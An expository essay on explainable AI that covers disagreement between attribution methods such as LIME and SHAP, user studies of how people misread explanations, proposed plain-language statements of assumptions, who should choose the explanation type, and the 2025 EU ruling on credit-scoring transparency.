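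To measure the disagreement, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, which make 15 possible pairs: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's value.

- **Criminal defendants:** they trained a neural network to predict the risk scores that COMPAS, a commercial system, had given to defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the rankings of the seven features were negatively correlated for at least some defendants.
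- **News articles:** they compared the 11 most important words in each sentence. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both explanations.
- **Photographs:** LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the better results are less impressive than they look. For the defendants, the explainers tended to agree more on which features were in the top five than on their order. But there were only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

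Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies (24, according to another passage), and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of such cases, but the gradient multiplied by the value in only 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Nearly another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful.

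In a study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using the method that was easiest to implement, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The researchers report that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but that is only 12 people. One participant did point out that a gradient may hold only very close to the input, which is a good reason to reject it for some questions and the kind of reason that someone who knew the assumptions would give.

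### Is it really a disagreement?

Sarpong and Commey reply that much of the reported disagreement is between methods that compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. For example, each extra £1,000 of income lowers the refused loan applicant's estimated risk by one percentage point, so the gradient for income is negative. Her attribution for income is +3 points, because she earns £3,000 less than the typical applicant. The gradient and the attribution are both correct, even though their signs are opposite. The same could be true of the bankruptcy that seemed to count both for and against a refusal.

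Krishna and colleagues' own results support this reply, because the explainers agreed when they measured similar things. On the data about defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and both measure only a slope. Integrated gradients, which multiplies a slope by the feature's distance from a reference, agreed with the gradient multiplied by the feature's value. But neither of the first two methods agreed with either of the last two.

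Sarpong and Commey propose four steps before anyone reports that two methods conflict.

1. Check that both explain the same output and divide the input into features in the same way.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate how far each result is from what a longer, more precise calculation would give.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps do not reveal a difference that could explain it.

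Imprecise calculation is unlikely to explain the disagreement about the defendants. Krishna and colleagues ran the explainers until the results settled, and with only seven features they could calculate the Shapley values exactly. Many of their comparisons would fail at the second step. An explainer that ranks the features differently each time it runs with the same settings would have a real problem. Programming errors can also produce disagreement. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested explainers on models with known answers and found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the explainers.

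The four steps can show that two explanations are compatible, but the user still has to choose between them. A loan officer who sees −1 and +3 for an applicant's income needs to know that −1 is the effect of an extra £1,000, while +3 reflects how the applicant compares with the typical applicant. The steps also require details of the value function and baseline, which many users do not have.

### Tests with a single answer key

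Researchers have also compared explainers unfairly. Camburu and colleagues object that researchers implied there is only one correct explanation when they tested the subset explainers L2X and INVASE against Shapley explainers.

One can easily construct data on which the two types agree, as they did in those tests. Suppose the outcome is *x₁x₂*, where each feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and eight other features have no effect. If *x₁* or *x₂* is missing, the average outcome is 0, so knowing only one of them does not help predict the outcome. The minimal sufficient subset is therefore {*x₁*, *x₂*}. The Shapley values divide the credit equally between the same two features and give the others none, so an explainer of either type can get a perfect score.

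The film review that contains both "good" and "nice" would not be a fair test of both types of explanation. An answer key that lists both words would penalize an explainer for omitting "good" when it correctly returns the subset {nice}, while a key that lists only "nice" would penalize a Shapley explainer for correctly giving 0.3 to "good".

The same thing can happen when all the explainers produce attributions. Rawal and colleagues report that tests on linear models commonly use the model's weights as the correct answer. In the loan model the weight for income is negative, so a test that counts matching signs would mark the applicant's correct Shapley value of +3 as an error. Other tests change the important features and measure how much the prediction moves. According to Rawal and colleagues, these changes can be chosen so that the test reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly and gives that method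 a perfect score.

Newer benchmarks are more explicit about what they reward. XAI-Units covers only attribution methods, so it does not mix them with subset explainers. Lee and colleagues built models by hand with particular behaviours, and for most of them they describe what a good attribution should show. One type of model relies on a feature whose value is zero, as a medical model might rely on a heart rate of zero. They expect a good explainer to give this feature some credit. But integrated gradients with a reference of zero always gives it none, just as it gives none to black pixels when the reference is all black. The low score would fairly warn anyone who wants to know whether the zero mattered, but it would not mean that the method had failed to compute the quantity it is defined to compute.

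Rawal and colleagues also state that their own test, AXE, measures how well one can predict the model's output from the features that an explanation ranks highest. The test uses those features alone to find the past cases most similar to the present one. The explanation scores well if the model's predictions for those cases match its prediction for the present one.

Judging an explanation by how well the features it names predict the model's output is reasonable, but it suits some questions better than others. If a feature the model ignores is almost perfectly correlated with one it uses, the two predict the output almost equally well, so an explanation that names the ignored feature could score about as well as one that names the feature in use. That may not matter to someone who wants to anticipate the model's predictions, but it would mislead someone who wants to change a prediction.

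### From misreading to a bad decision

In these studies, people misread charts, approved a doubtful model in a survey and chose between explanations for weak reasons. More serious harms are still mostly feared rather than observed. Krishna and colleagues warn that people who rely on misleading explanations may deploy racially biased models or recommend the wrong treatment, but their participants only compared charts made from public data. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, who observed a company's data science team using intuition about which features ought to matter as a key part of developing its models. This evidence is closer to everyday practice, but it does not show that anyone was harmed.

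None of these studies traces a refused loan, a wrong diagnosis or a bail decision in a working system to a misread explanation. To do so, researchers would need to know which version of the explanation the person received, how they understood it, and what happened next. The studies also did not compare people who had learned about the value function or baseline with people who had not, so we cannot tell how many mistakes such knowledge would prevent. We can learn little from them about loan applicants or patients, because nearly all the participants worked with or studied machine learning.

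The following case is therefore only an illustration of how someone could make a bad decision by treating a conditional attribution as advice about what to change. The closest evidence is from the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which one of the five questions was about which change would reverse a prediction.

Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk from their total debt alone. The estimate is 10% for someone who owes £20,000, the average, and rises by two percentage points for every further £1,000. The lender refuses anyone above 17%. A woman who owes £25,000 gets an estimate of 20%, so the lender refuses her. She has six credit cards, and the average is four. The model does not use the number of cards, but past applicants with six cards owed £24,000 on average.

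Her explanation uses conditional Shapley values. Someone who knew only that she had six cards would expect an estimate of 18%, which is 8 points above the average. The table shows how the explainer divides up the 10-point difference between her actual estimate and the average.

| Feature | Added if it comes first | Added if it comes second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 2 | 6 |
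| Number of cards | 8 | 0 | 4 |

She reads this as "six cards add 4 points to your risk". She needs to lose only 3 points, and closing two cards seems easier than paying off debt. She closes them, expecting an estimate of 16%, and applies again. The model still estimates 20%, because her debt has not changed, and the lender refuses her a second time.

The conditional values were calculated correctly, but the applicant needed to know what the model would do if she changed something. Interventional values would have given all 10 points to debt and none to the cards. The conditional values understate how much she could gain by paying off debt, since reducing it to the average would save her 10 points, not 6. A counterfactual explanation would have been even more useful, because it could have shown her that paying off £1,500 was enough to get the loan.

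## What should users be told, and do they understand it?

Camburu suggests that every paper introducing an explainer, or a way of testing explainers, should have a "Specifications" section. This section would make the assumptions behind explanations known by setting out the method's intended behaviour, strengths and limitations.

In one example from her thesis, Camburu tested LIME, KernelSHAP and L2X on neural networks that score beer reviews in two steps, first selecting some of the words and then computing a score from those words alone. She counted an error whenever an explainer gave the top rank to a word that the network had not selected. LIME made this error in 14.79% of the reviews in the aroma test. In the Specifications section, Camburu warns that these are errors only for readers who want a pointwise explanation, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP are meant to give neighbourhood explanations.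 She adds that a perfect score would not prove an explainer faithful. Someone who saw only the results table could easily mistake 14.79% for the rate at which LIME fails at the task it was designed for.

Such a section would help other researchers, but loan applicants and patients do not read papers about explainers.

### Fact sheets and checklists

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, had already made a longer proposal. Their fact sheet has 36 items in five groups:

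- **functional**, such as the kinds of model and data the explainer can handle;
- **operational**, such as the background knowledge people need;
- **usability**, such as whether the explanation is brief and helps people to act;
- **safety**, such as how much the explanation reveals about the training data;
- **validation**, meaning the user studies or artificial tests that support the method.

Sokol and Flach compare the sheets to nutrition labels on food. The sheets are mainly for researchers and engineers who design or choose explainers, and then for regulators. Sokol and Flach also hope that the public will skim them. An item such as computational complexity would mean little to a patient, but other items do matter to end users. For example, they say that most explanations are not causal, and that users need an explicit warning about this.

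Sarpong and Commey offer their ten-item checklist to authors and reviewers. Its three blocks cover the question, the method and the evidence. One of their filled-in examples is for a model that estimates the risk of default from 14 features. The explainer is TreeSHAP with the interventional value function and 1,000 reference cases from the training data. They record the calculation as exact, give the explanation's infidelity score as 0.012, and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

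Another researcher could use most of this to check the result. A loan officer could do little with the infidelity score but would benefit from the warning. A higher income also lowers the debt-to-income ratio, so the figures for the two features should be read together. An applicant would want to know the average estimate for the 1,000 reference cases, because all her figures start from it, but the example does not give it.

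### What each reader needs

The table lists the items from both proposals in plainer words, sorted by what the reader has to do. An auditor would need both the developer's list and the applicant's.

| Reader | Purpose | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reproduce the result | The exact model and output; how the explainer divides the input into features; the reference data and value function; the number of samples and the random seeds; the results of any checks on the explainer |
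| Professional | Act on the result | Whether it explains the score or the decision; the comparison case; which features overlap; how reliable the prediction and the explanation are in this case; the uses it is meant for |
| Person affected | Contest the result | The facts about her that the model used; the comparison case; whether other changes would also have led to a different decision; what she cannot conclude |

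The facts the model used are easy to overlook because they are not an assumption. Sarpong and Commey include the input in their checklist so that others can reproduce the attribution, but an applicant can also use it to find a mistake. Suppose the lender recorded two missed payments for the refused applicant when she had missed only one. If each missed payment adds the same amount, her correct estimate is 24.5%, and the lender should have accepted her. She could successfully challenge the refusal without knowing what a Shapley value is.

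An expert in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations the European Union's data protection law requires, made a similar point about SHAP charts. The expert said customers would know where to inquire further and "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". But some of the other experts found the charts confusing, and two thought they might mislead people. A person who misreads a chart may contest the decision on the wrong grounds.

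### Four questions for everyone

Developers can work through a long checklist. For everyone else, a short core seems more realistic, with answers to four questions next to every explanation:

1. What question does this explanation answer?
2. What does it compare the case with?
3. What does it leave out?
4. What should you not conclude from it?

An expert could work out the fourth answer from the other three, but it still needs stating because the studies described below suggest that most people will not work it out.

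The answers can be short, as the refused applicant's case shows. Each explanation below comes with two sentences about its assumptions. The first covers the question and the comparison, and the second covers what the explanation leaves out and what she should not conclude from it. As before, £1,000 of debt counts for one percentage point.

**Interventional Shapley values**

- *Explanation:* Missed payments added 11 percentage points to your estimated risk, debt added 8 and income added 3, while your years in your job took off 2.
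- *Assumptions:* These figures divide up the gap between your estimated risk of 30% and the 10% of a typical past applicant (no missed payments, £6,000 of debt, £27,000 a year, four years in the job), counting only facts that the model itself uses. They do not show which facts were enough for the refusal, and you should not use them to predict what a change in your circumstances would do.

**Sufficient subset**

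- *Explanation:* Your missed payments and your debt were enough for a refusal.
- *Assumptions:* We would refuse anyone with the same missed payments and debt whose income and years in the job matched those of a typical past applicant. Your income also affected your score, and we might accept someone with the same missed payments and debt but a higher income.

**Counterfactual**

- *Explanation:* We would have accepted you if you had owed £5,000 less.
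- *Assumptions:* This is one of several changes that would have brought your estimated risk down to 25%, the most we accept, with everything else in your application unchanged. It does not mean that debt counted most against you, and we may use a different model if you apply again.

The statements contain no technical terms, so they replace "interventional" with "counting only facts that the model itself uses". That wording would be false for conditional Shapley values, so the lender has to find out which version its software computes before choosing the statement.

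The warning about predicting changes is stricter than this simple model requires, but standard wording also has to be safe for more complicated models.

### People with technical training

The 46 participants in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* had data science experience, but most had never used an explainer such as LIME or SHAP. Each saw explanations from either LIME or SHAP for a model that sorted homes into three price classes. In a trial run, people had relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

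After studying three explained examples, participants answered four questions about how the features of a new home affected the prediction. They then answered the same questions about a second home, which was closer to the boundary between two price classes. Participants earned two points for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

| Explainer | Average score, home far from the boundary | Average score, home near the boundary |
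|---|---|---|
| SHAP (22 people) | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME (24 people) | 5.42 | 6.0 |

The drop for SHAP was statistically significant, but the small rise for LIME was not. The comparison used only one home of each kind, so something else about the second home may have made it harder. If the drop is general, it is a problem for applicants who narrowly miss a cut-off, because they have the most to gain from understanding the decision.

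Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. The researchers asked 20 of them which home had been harder, and 15 chose the first, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second correctly.

Many complaints were about more basic things than a baseline or a value function. The scale of the SHAP charts changed from case to case, so a long bar could stand for a tiny contribution. LIME gave different ranges for the same feature in homes of the same class, such as "below 0.26" for one and "0.26 to 0.36" for another, with no explanation. One LIME user did not understand the ranges until the researchers explained them. Users need to be able to read the chart before a statement of assumptions can help them.

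### People without technical training

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, surveyed 200 people, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, they judged one statement about something it showed and another about something that could not be determined from it.

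When asked what an explanation showed, 85% of participants were right about a map of how two features affect the prediction, 68% about a chart of feature importance, 53% about a counterfactual and 50% about a diagram of the model. They did worse on what the explanations did not show. The best result was for the counterfactual, where only 39% realised that it does not show how important the listed features are.

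According to its caption, the importance chart showed "how important each biomarker is overall". The second statement was about a feature's influence on one person's result, which the chart could not settle. Most participants misjudged this statement, and they were more confident than those who judged it correctly. The caption was accurate, but it did not warn that the chart could not be used to judge individual results. This is some support for the fourth question in the short core, although everyone saw the caption, so the survey cannot show whether a different one would have worked better. The chart also described the model as a whole, unlike the loan applicant's attribution.

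In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked more closely at how such mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied alone. All nine could read what each explanation directly showed, but they also drew conclusions it did not support.

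| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP attribution | The sign and size of a feature's contribution show what would happen if the feature changed | 4 of 9 |
| SHAP attribution | The signs show which way to change the features to improve the score | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The features it lists mattered most to the original score | 7 of 9 |
| Curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how important the feature was | 9 of 9 |
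| Curves | The same curves apply to other applicants | 9 of 9 |

One participant reasoned from the attribution that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The mistake about counterfactuals would also mislead the refused loan applicant, because the counterfactual mentions only her debt, even though her missed payments added more to her risk.

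The interviews probably exaggerate how often people make these mistakes unprompted. The researchers asked the same four questions about every explanation, even though none contained the answers to all four. Asking which three features had the biggest impact implies that the explanation contains the answer, so some participants may have guessed out of politeness. Still, the reasons they gave show which assumptions people make naturally.

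All nine also assumed they could add up the effects of several changes read from separate curves. Xuan and colleagues do not count this as a mistake, but it is safe only if the features do not interact in the model, and single-feature curves cannot show whether they do. Even specialists can overlook an assumption when deciding what an explanation supports.

### More explanations, more text, or a correction?

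Providing the missing information did not reliably help participants in the same interviews. Xuan and colleagues next showed them all three explanations, which together answered every question, but participants tended to use their favorite for everything. If another explanation seemed to agree with it, they took this as confirmation, and if two conflicted, some ignored the one they liked less. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. One participant read the feature attribution and still believed that the features listed in the counterfactual were the important ones.

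Seeing several types of explanation may therefore not be enough for users to understand them better. The participants had the right explanation in front of them, but they had no indication that they had misread the other one.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question that the current explanation cannot answer, the Navigator tells them so and gives the reason. For example, it might explain that a curve shows how the score responds to changes in a feature but not how much the feature contributed to the present score. It then provides an explanation that does answer the question. In an online study with 316 participants, the Navigator significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, for both feature attributions and curves.

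The design draws on research into how people give up misconceptions. Xuan and colleagues cite a finding that telling people a belief is false works better with a supporting explanation than without one. If that holds here, a bare warning such as "do not use these figures to predict changes" may achieve little. The lender could improve it by also telling the applicant where to find out what a change would do.

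Other researchers have added text without correcting any misreading. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same researchers, which compared a prediction alone, a LIME or SHAP chart, and a chart with a summary written by ChatGPT. People strongly preferred the chart with the summary, but the survey measured only how well they felt they understood. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that people often think they understand more than they can demonstrate in objective tests. A fluent summary could widen that gap by making a chart feel clear without mentioning the baseline or what the chart leaves out.

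None of these studies tested the effect of adding only a statement of assumptions to an explanation. The Navigator comes closest, but it also adds a second explanation and a conversation, so we can't tell how much the statement contributed to its success. The case for the short core is therefore based on the mistakes people make without it, and none of these studies tested whether it would prevent them.

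### Overload and false confidence

Xuan and colleagues prefer to disclose a limit only when a user's question goes beyond it. They object to listing every assumption at the start because an explainer can involve many, and users would have to work out which ones matter to their question. Sokol and Flach likewise include brevity among their 36 items and say that an explanation should not overwhelm people with unnecessary information.

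This is a good reason not to send an applicant all ten items of a checklist, but disclosure on request fails when people do not ask. The woman who closed two credit cards thought she already knew what her explanation meant, so she would have had no reason to ask a chatbot about it. In the 2023 survey by Xuan and colleagues, the people who misread the importance chart were more confident than the others, and they are presumably less likely to ask. Applicants who receive a refusal letter cannot ask it questions. It seems better to print the two sentences with every explanation and provide the rest on request.

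Disclosure could also make people trust an explanation too much. Sokol and Flach cite research suggesting that people are more inclined to believe something simply because they have seen an explanation of it. A lender that openly lists the limits of its explanation may seem honest, and an applicant may then be less inclined to challenge a wrong decision. None of the studies above measured this effect, but the possibility is a reason to write statements that rule out specific mistakes. A lender can easily say "This explanation has limitations", but that rules out no particular mistake. "It does not mean that debt counted most against you" is more useful because it contradicts a conclusion that seven of the nine people interviewed drew from a similar explanation.

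Even a well-written statement describes only what the explainer is supposed to compute. If the explainer is unfaithful to the model, an applicant can understand every assumption and still be misled about why she was refused. She cannot detect this from the letter, so someone with access to the model has to check the explanation before the lender sends it.

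## Who should choose the type of explanation?

A lender could print any of three correct explanations in the refused applicant's letter: the attribution, the sufficient subset or the counterfactual. She would learn from the attribution that her income counted against her, but not from the counterfactual, which includes only her debt. Unless she has a say, the lender or its software supplier decides which explanation she gets.

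### The argument for user choice

Camburu concludes in her thesis that the choice is "best left in the hands of the users". Her argument takes only a few sentences and has four steps.

1. A prediction can have more than one correct explanation.
2. Each type of explanation has its own strengths and limitations, so different types may suit different uses.
3. Users know what they need the explanation for.
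4. Users should therefore choose the type, provided that someone has told them how the types differ.

She does not state step 3, but the argument needs it, because otherwise there would be no reason to prefer users to anyone else.

The argument also depends on who the users are. Camburu and colleagues write about users who "pick an explainer". Their argument is convincing for a data scientist, who can install a Shapley explainer and a subset explainer and compare the results. But a loan applicant cannot run either explainer on the lender's model, and a doctor may have to use whatever explainer came with the hospital's software.

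Step 1 is true regardless of who reads the explanation. Step 2 has some support, but much more for some questions than for others. Camburu calls for a comprehensive user study of how much people benefit from each type of explanation and from both together. So she was recommending user choice before anyone had shown that end users benefit from having the right type.

Step 3 is only partly true of an applicant. She knows she wants the loan but may not know whether to contest the refusal or to pay off some debt and reapply. She should contest it if the lender recorded a missed payment that never happened, but look for something to change if the record is right. She may have to see an explanation before she can tell what she needs one for.

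The condition in step 4 is the hardest to meet, because explaining how the types differ would first require correcting people's mistakes about each one, such as assuming that the features in a counterfactual were the ones that mattered most.

For end users, the argument supports only the conclusion that their purposes should determine which type of explanation they get, not that they should choose it themselves. They can state their purposes and leave the choice of type to others, just as a patient can say what she wants from a treatment without choosing the drug.

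### Offering the choice in software

AutoML software builds a model automatically by trying many kinds of model and many settings, and it often produces explanations as well. Katakam (2026) argues in *AGOP-IxG* that this software should let users choose the attribution method, instead of fixing one by convention, and should show them how accurate each method has proved.

His main reason is that no method did best on every test. He compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, and his own method, which filters out the parts of the gradient that vary little across the training data. On three artificial tasks, his method ranked the features most accurately. Its rank correlation with the right answer was 0.53 on the task with interacting features, compared with 0.47 for SHAP and 0.23 for LIME. On the linear task, however, LIME was almost as good overall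 (0.70 against 0.71) and slightly better at picking out the most important features. On two real datasets, one of them about credit card defaults, the scores of all five methods were within 3% of one another.

The users in this proposal are again the people who build models. Katakam, who works at the finance company Credit Karma, also advises them to match the method to whoever will read the explanation. A report on one refused credit application needs to be accurate about that case, whereas someone deciding which features to keep in a model needs an accurate ranking of the features overall. The model builder would therefore choose on the applicant's behalf.

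The accuracy figures could also mislead the practitioner. Katakam took the right answers from the formulas that had generated the data, so his tests measure how well an explanation matches those formulas, not how well it matches what the model used. His neural networks fitted the training data perfectly, including the random errors he had added, so they may have relied partly on features that the formulas ignore. An explainer that faithfully reported this would score lower than one that filtered it out. For a similar reason, he excludes cases that the network got wrong, but a network can also reach a right answer using irrelevant features. A menu of methods would need to state what each accuracy figure refers to.

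Computing time also limits which types of explanation users can choose. Katakam estimates that explaining a million decisions a day would take about nine hours of computing with SHAP and less than two minutes with his own method. A lender could offer slow methods on request, but would have a reason not to run them for everyone.

### Preference and benefit

If end users could choose the type of explanation, they might choose one that they like but that does not help them. The most direct evidence comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Its participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system, designed to be wrong about a quarter of the plates, gave 65 of the participants a recommended answer with an explanation. For half of the plates,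 the explanation listed the ingredients that the system had recognised. For the other half, it showed four plates that the system had identified as similar.

Of these participants, 63% preferred the system that listed ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful. When the recommendation was right, they did about equally well with both types of explanation, answering 81% of questions correctly with ingredients and 78% with similar plates. When it was wrong, the ingredient lists that most of them preferred left them less able to notice the mistake, and they answered only 48% correctly, compared with 63% with similar plates.

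Preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the similar plates. Eight of the eleven people who did the original task while thinking aloud in a laboratory also preferred them. One laboratory participant who saw similar plates often judged the food first and then used the system's answer as a check. This may be why similar plates made errors easier to catch.

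The loss occurred only when the system was wrong, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types. Group averages also cannot show whether the people who preferred ingredient lists were the ones who did worse with them. The experiment shows that the type people prefer can differ from the type that helps them more, but it does not show which of Camburu's types people would wrongly prefer, because neither type it tested corresponds to a Shapley explanation or a minimal sufficient subset.

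*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar finding about recommender systems. Tsai and Brusilovsky studied twelve visual and three textual explanations for recommendations to conference attendees. Participants preferred the visual explanations, but the type they preferred was not always the most effective.

A survey of users' preferences cannot settle who should choose the type of explanation. Weitz, Zellner and André (2022), in *What Do End-Users Really Want?*, showed 92 people mock-ups of a phone app that detects stress. One explanation let them change the measurements and see the result, another showed the features as circles of different sizes, and a third let them ask the app questions. When asked which they would use in daily life, 56.8% chose the one that let them ask questions, although their satisfaction with the three did not differ significantly.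 The study did not measure whether any of the explanations helped people understand the app or manage their stress, so we don't know whether the majority chose well.

The best defense of user choice is that these choices were not informed. The people judging plates of food did not know that they caught more errors with one type of explanation than with the other. Some might have changed their minds if told, and Camburu asks only that informed users should choose. But users would then also need to know how well people perform with each type, as well as what it means, and for most types nobody knows how well people perform.

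### Time and knowledge

A person who has just received a refusal or a diagnosis may not want to compare types of explanation, though people say they would spend time on a single one. In the survey by Weitz and colleagues, only 6.5% said they would spend less than a minute on the stress app's explanation, and 30.4% said more than five minutes. But they were answering a hypothetical question in a paid survey, about an app that gives users feedback on their own bodies. Willingness to spend time was also weakly correlated (0.27) with interest in technology, so a system that relies on users to compare types would probably serve technically minded people best.

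Other research suggests that requiring people to open an explanation themselves affects who benefits from it. Conati and colleagues describe two studies by Millecamp and others of a music recommender. When users had to open the explanations, the effect on their confidence in their playlists depended on how much they enjoy thinking hard. In the second study, the explanations were always visible and this trait no longer made a difference, but other traits had effects, so constant visibility does not make everyone respond alike.

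A defender of user choice can reply that users don't need technical knowledge to choose. Almost none of the people Weitz and colleagues surveyed had heard of explainable AI, but they could still say which questions they would be likely to ask. They wanted to know why the app made its prediction, how it reached it, and what they would have to change to get a different one. They showed no clear interest in why it didn't make another prediction. An applicant would need to know much less to choose from a menu of such questions than to choose between "interventional Shapley values" and "minimal sufficient subset".

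### Choosing the answer one wants

People can also use a free choice to get the answer they hoped for. Some participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues chose explanations because these matched their intuition. A loan officer reviewing a refusal could keep switching types until one seemed to support the original decision. An applicant could settle on the explanation with the least about her missed payments, and then work on the wrong problem.

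The risk is greater when the officer chooses, because someone else bears the consequences. The lender can reduce it fairly easily by requiring officers to state their question before they see any explanation, and by recording that question. This requirement is reasonable because someone who chooses a type for its purpose does not need to see the result first. Officers could still look at other types afterwards, as long as the record shows everything they looked at.

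### Different readers of one decision

Even if every user chose well, users of the same prediction might choose different types of explanation. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which clinical researchers preferred explanations about the data, while practising clinicians preferred scientific ones. A loan officer may want the full attribution to check whether a refusal was reasonable, while the applicant wants to know what to change.

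It is reasonable to give the officer and the applicant different explanations, but they may later have to discuss the same decision. The officer's attribution would show income adding 3 percentage points to the applicant's risk, while her letter might say that missed payments and debt were enough for the refusal. She could easily conclude that one of the documents was false. To avoid this, the officer should be able to see the explanation she received, and each document should state the question it answers.

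### Why not leave it to the provider?

These objections weaken the case for letting end users choose freely, but they don't show that the explanation's provider would choose better. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the answer depends on whether the provider and the user want the same thing. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants its explanations to be as useful as possible to the doctors who use it. In such a cooperative setting, the provider has good reason to look for the best type.

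Bordt and colleagues' main example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank benefits from an explanation that is hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that because several explanations are defensible, a provider can select a favourable one without outsiders detecting it and without saying anything plainly false about the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who wrote a paper on advice to rejected applicants titled "Explanation hacking".

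Bordt and colleagues also doubt that such explanations deserve the trust they are meant to create. We trust a human expert partly because we can test her claims over time, and because she would lose our trust if they proved wrong. An applicant who gets one letter from a lender and never deals with it again has neither safeguard, and is also unlikely to recognise a misleading explanation. According to *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, misleading explanations made participants in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment almost ten times more trusting than truthful ones did.

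A provider may also favor an explanation because it brings in more money. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical market in which advertisers sponsor explanations and share the revenue with providers. A rejected job applicant could correctly be told that she would have got an interview if she had learned Python. But if business schools pay more for advertising, the provider may prefer to tell her that she needed an MBA from a top school. Both explanations could pass the usual tests of quality, but the MBA would probably cost her far more. According to the paper, research and law at the time placed few if any constraints on which explanation a provider selects.

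Even well-meaning providers have reasons to limit what they explain. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that brief explanations let businesses protect their trade secrets and make it harder for people to game the model. It adds that a business can adapt an explanation to a person's needs only by finding out more about her life, which reduces her privacy. This is a reason to let the applicant take part in the choice, since she already knows whether she could pay off £5,000 and can ask about it without giving the lender a full account of her finances.

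Letting users choose would not remove the provider's power, however. If the lender computes every explanation, the applicant controls only the type, and the lender still controls the other assumptions behind it. Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that explanations computed after the decision are unsuitable for adversarial settings. They would prefer outside examiners to test the model's decisions directly. They also argue that anyone unwilling to give the provider any discretion should require models whose workings people can understand.

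This argument is persuasive where the aim is to find discrimination, because an examiner learns more from querying the model than from the lender's explanations. It is less persuasive for the applicant's own questions, because she still doesn't know what to change even if an examiner has declared the model fair. The two sides' interests also partly overlap, since a lender earns money from applicants who return with a lower risk. And the applicant can eventually check one kind of explanation herself. If the lender says that £5,000 less debt would be enough, and commits to that answer for six months, she can reduce her debt and reapply to find out whether it was true.

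### What the law already fixes

In some places, the law limits the provider's choice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues noted that it was still unsettled what this required, and that the EU's highest court would have to decide. The court ruled on the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

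The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. According to the judgment, published by the online law library BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although its assessment had treated her as not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling considered that the firm had already given her enough information.

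She went back to court, where an expert listed what the firm should disclose. The list included the data the firm had used about her, the mathematical formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to release a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Austrian judges then asked the EU court what the GDPR requires.

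The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see. A national law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

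The ruling narrows the choice of explanation but does not give that choice to the applicant. The suggestion about different data favours counterfactuals, but the Court of Justice of the European Union presents it as one suitable way to be clear and does not require it in every case. A counterfactual alone would probably not be enough. If the lender says only "We would have accepted you if you had owed £5,000 less", the applicant does not learn that it also used her income and her years in the job. Conditional Shapley values would be risky because they can give credit to facts that the model never used. An interventional attribution in plain words, together with a counterfactual, seems closer to what the ruling describes, although no court has ruled on those types by name in this case.

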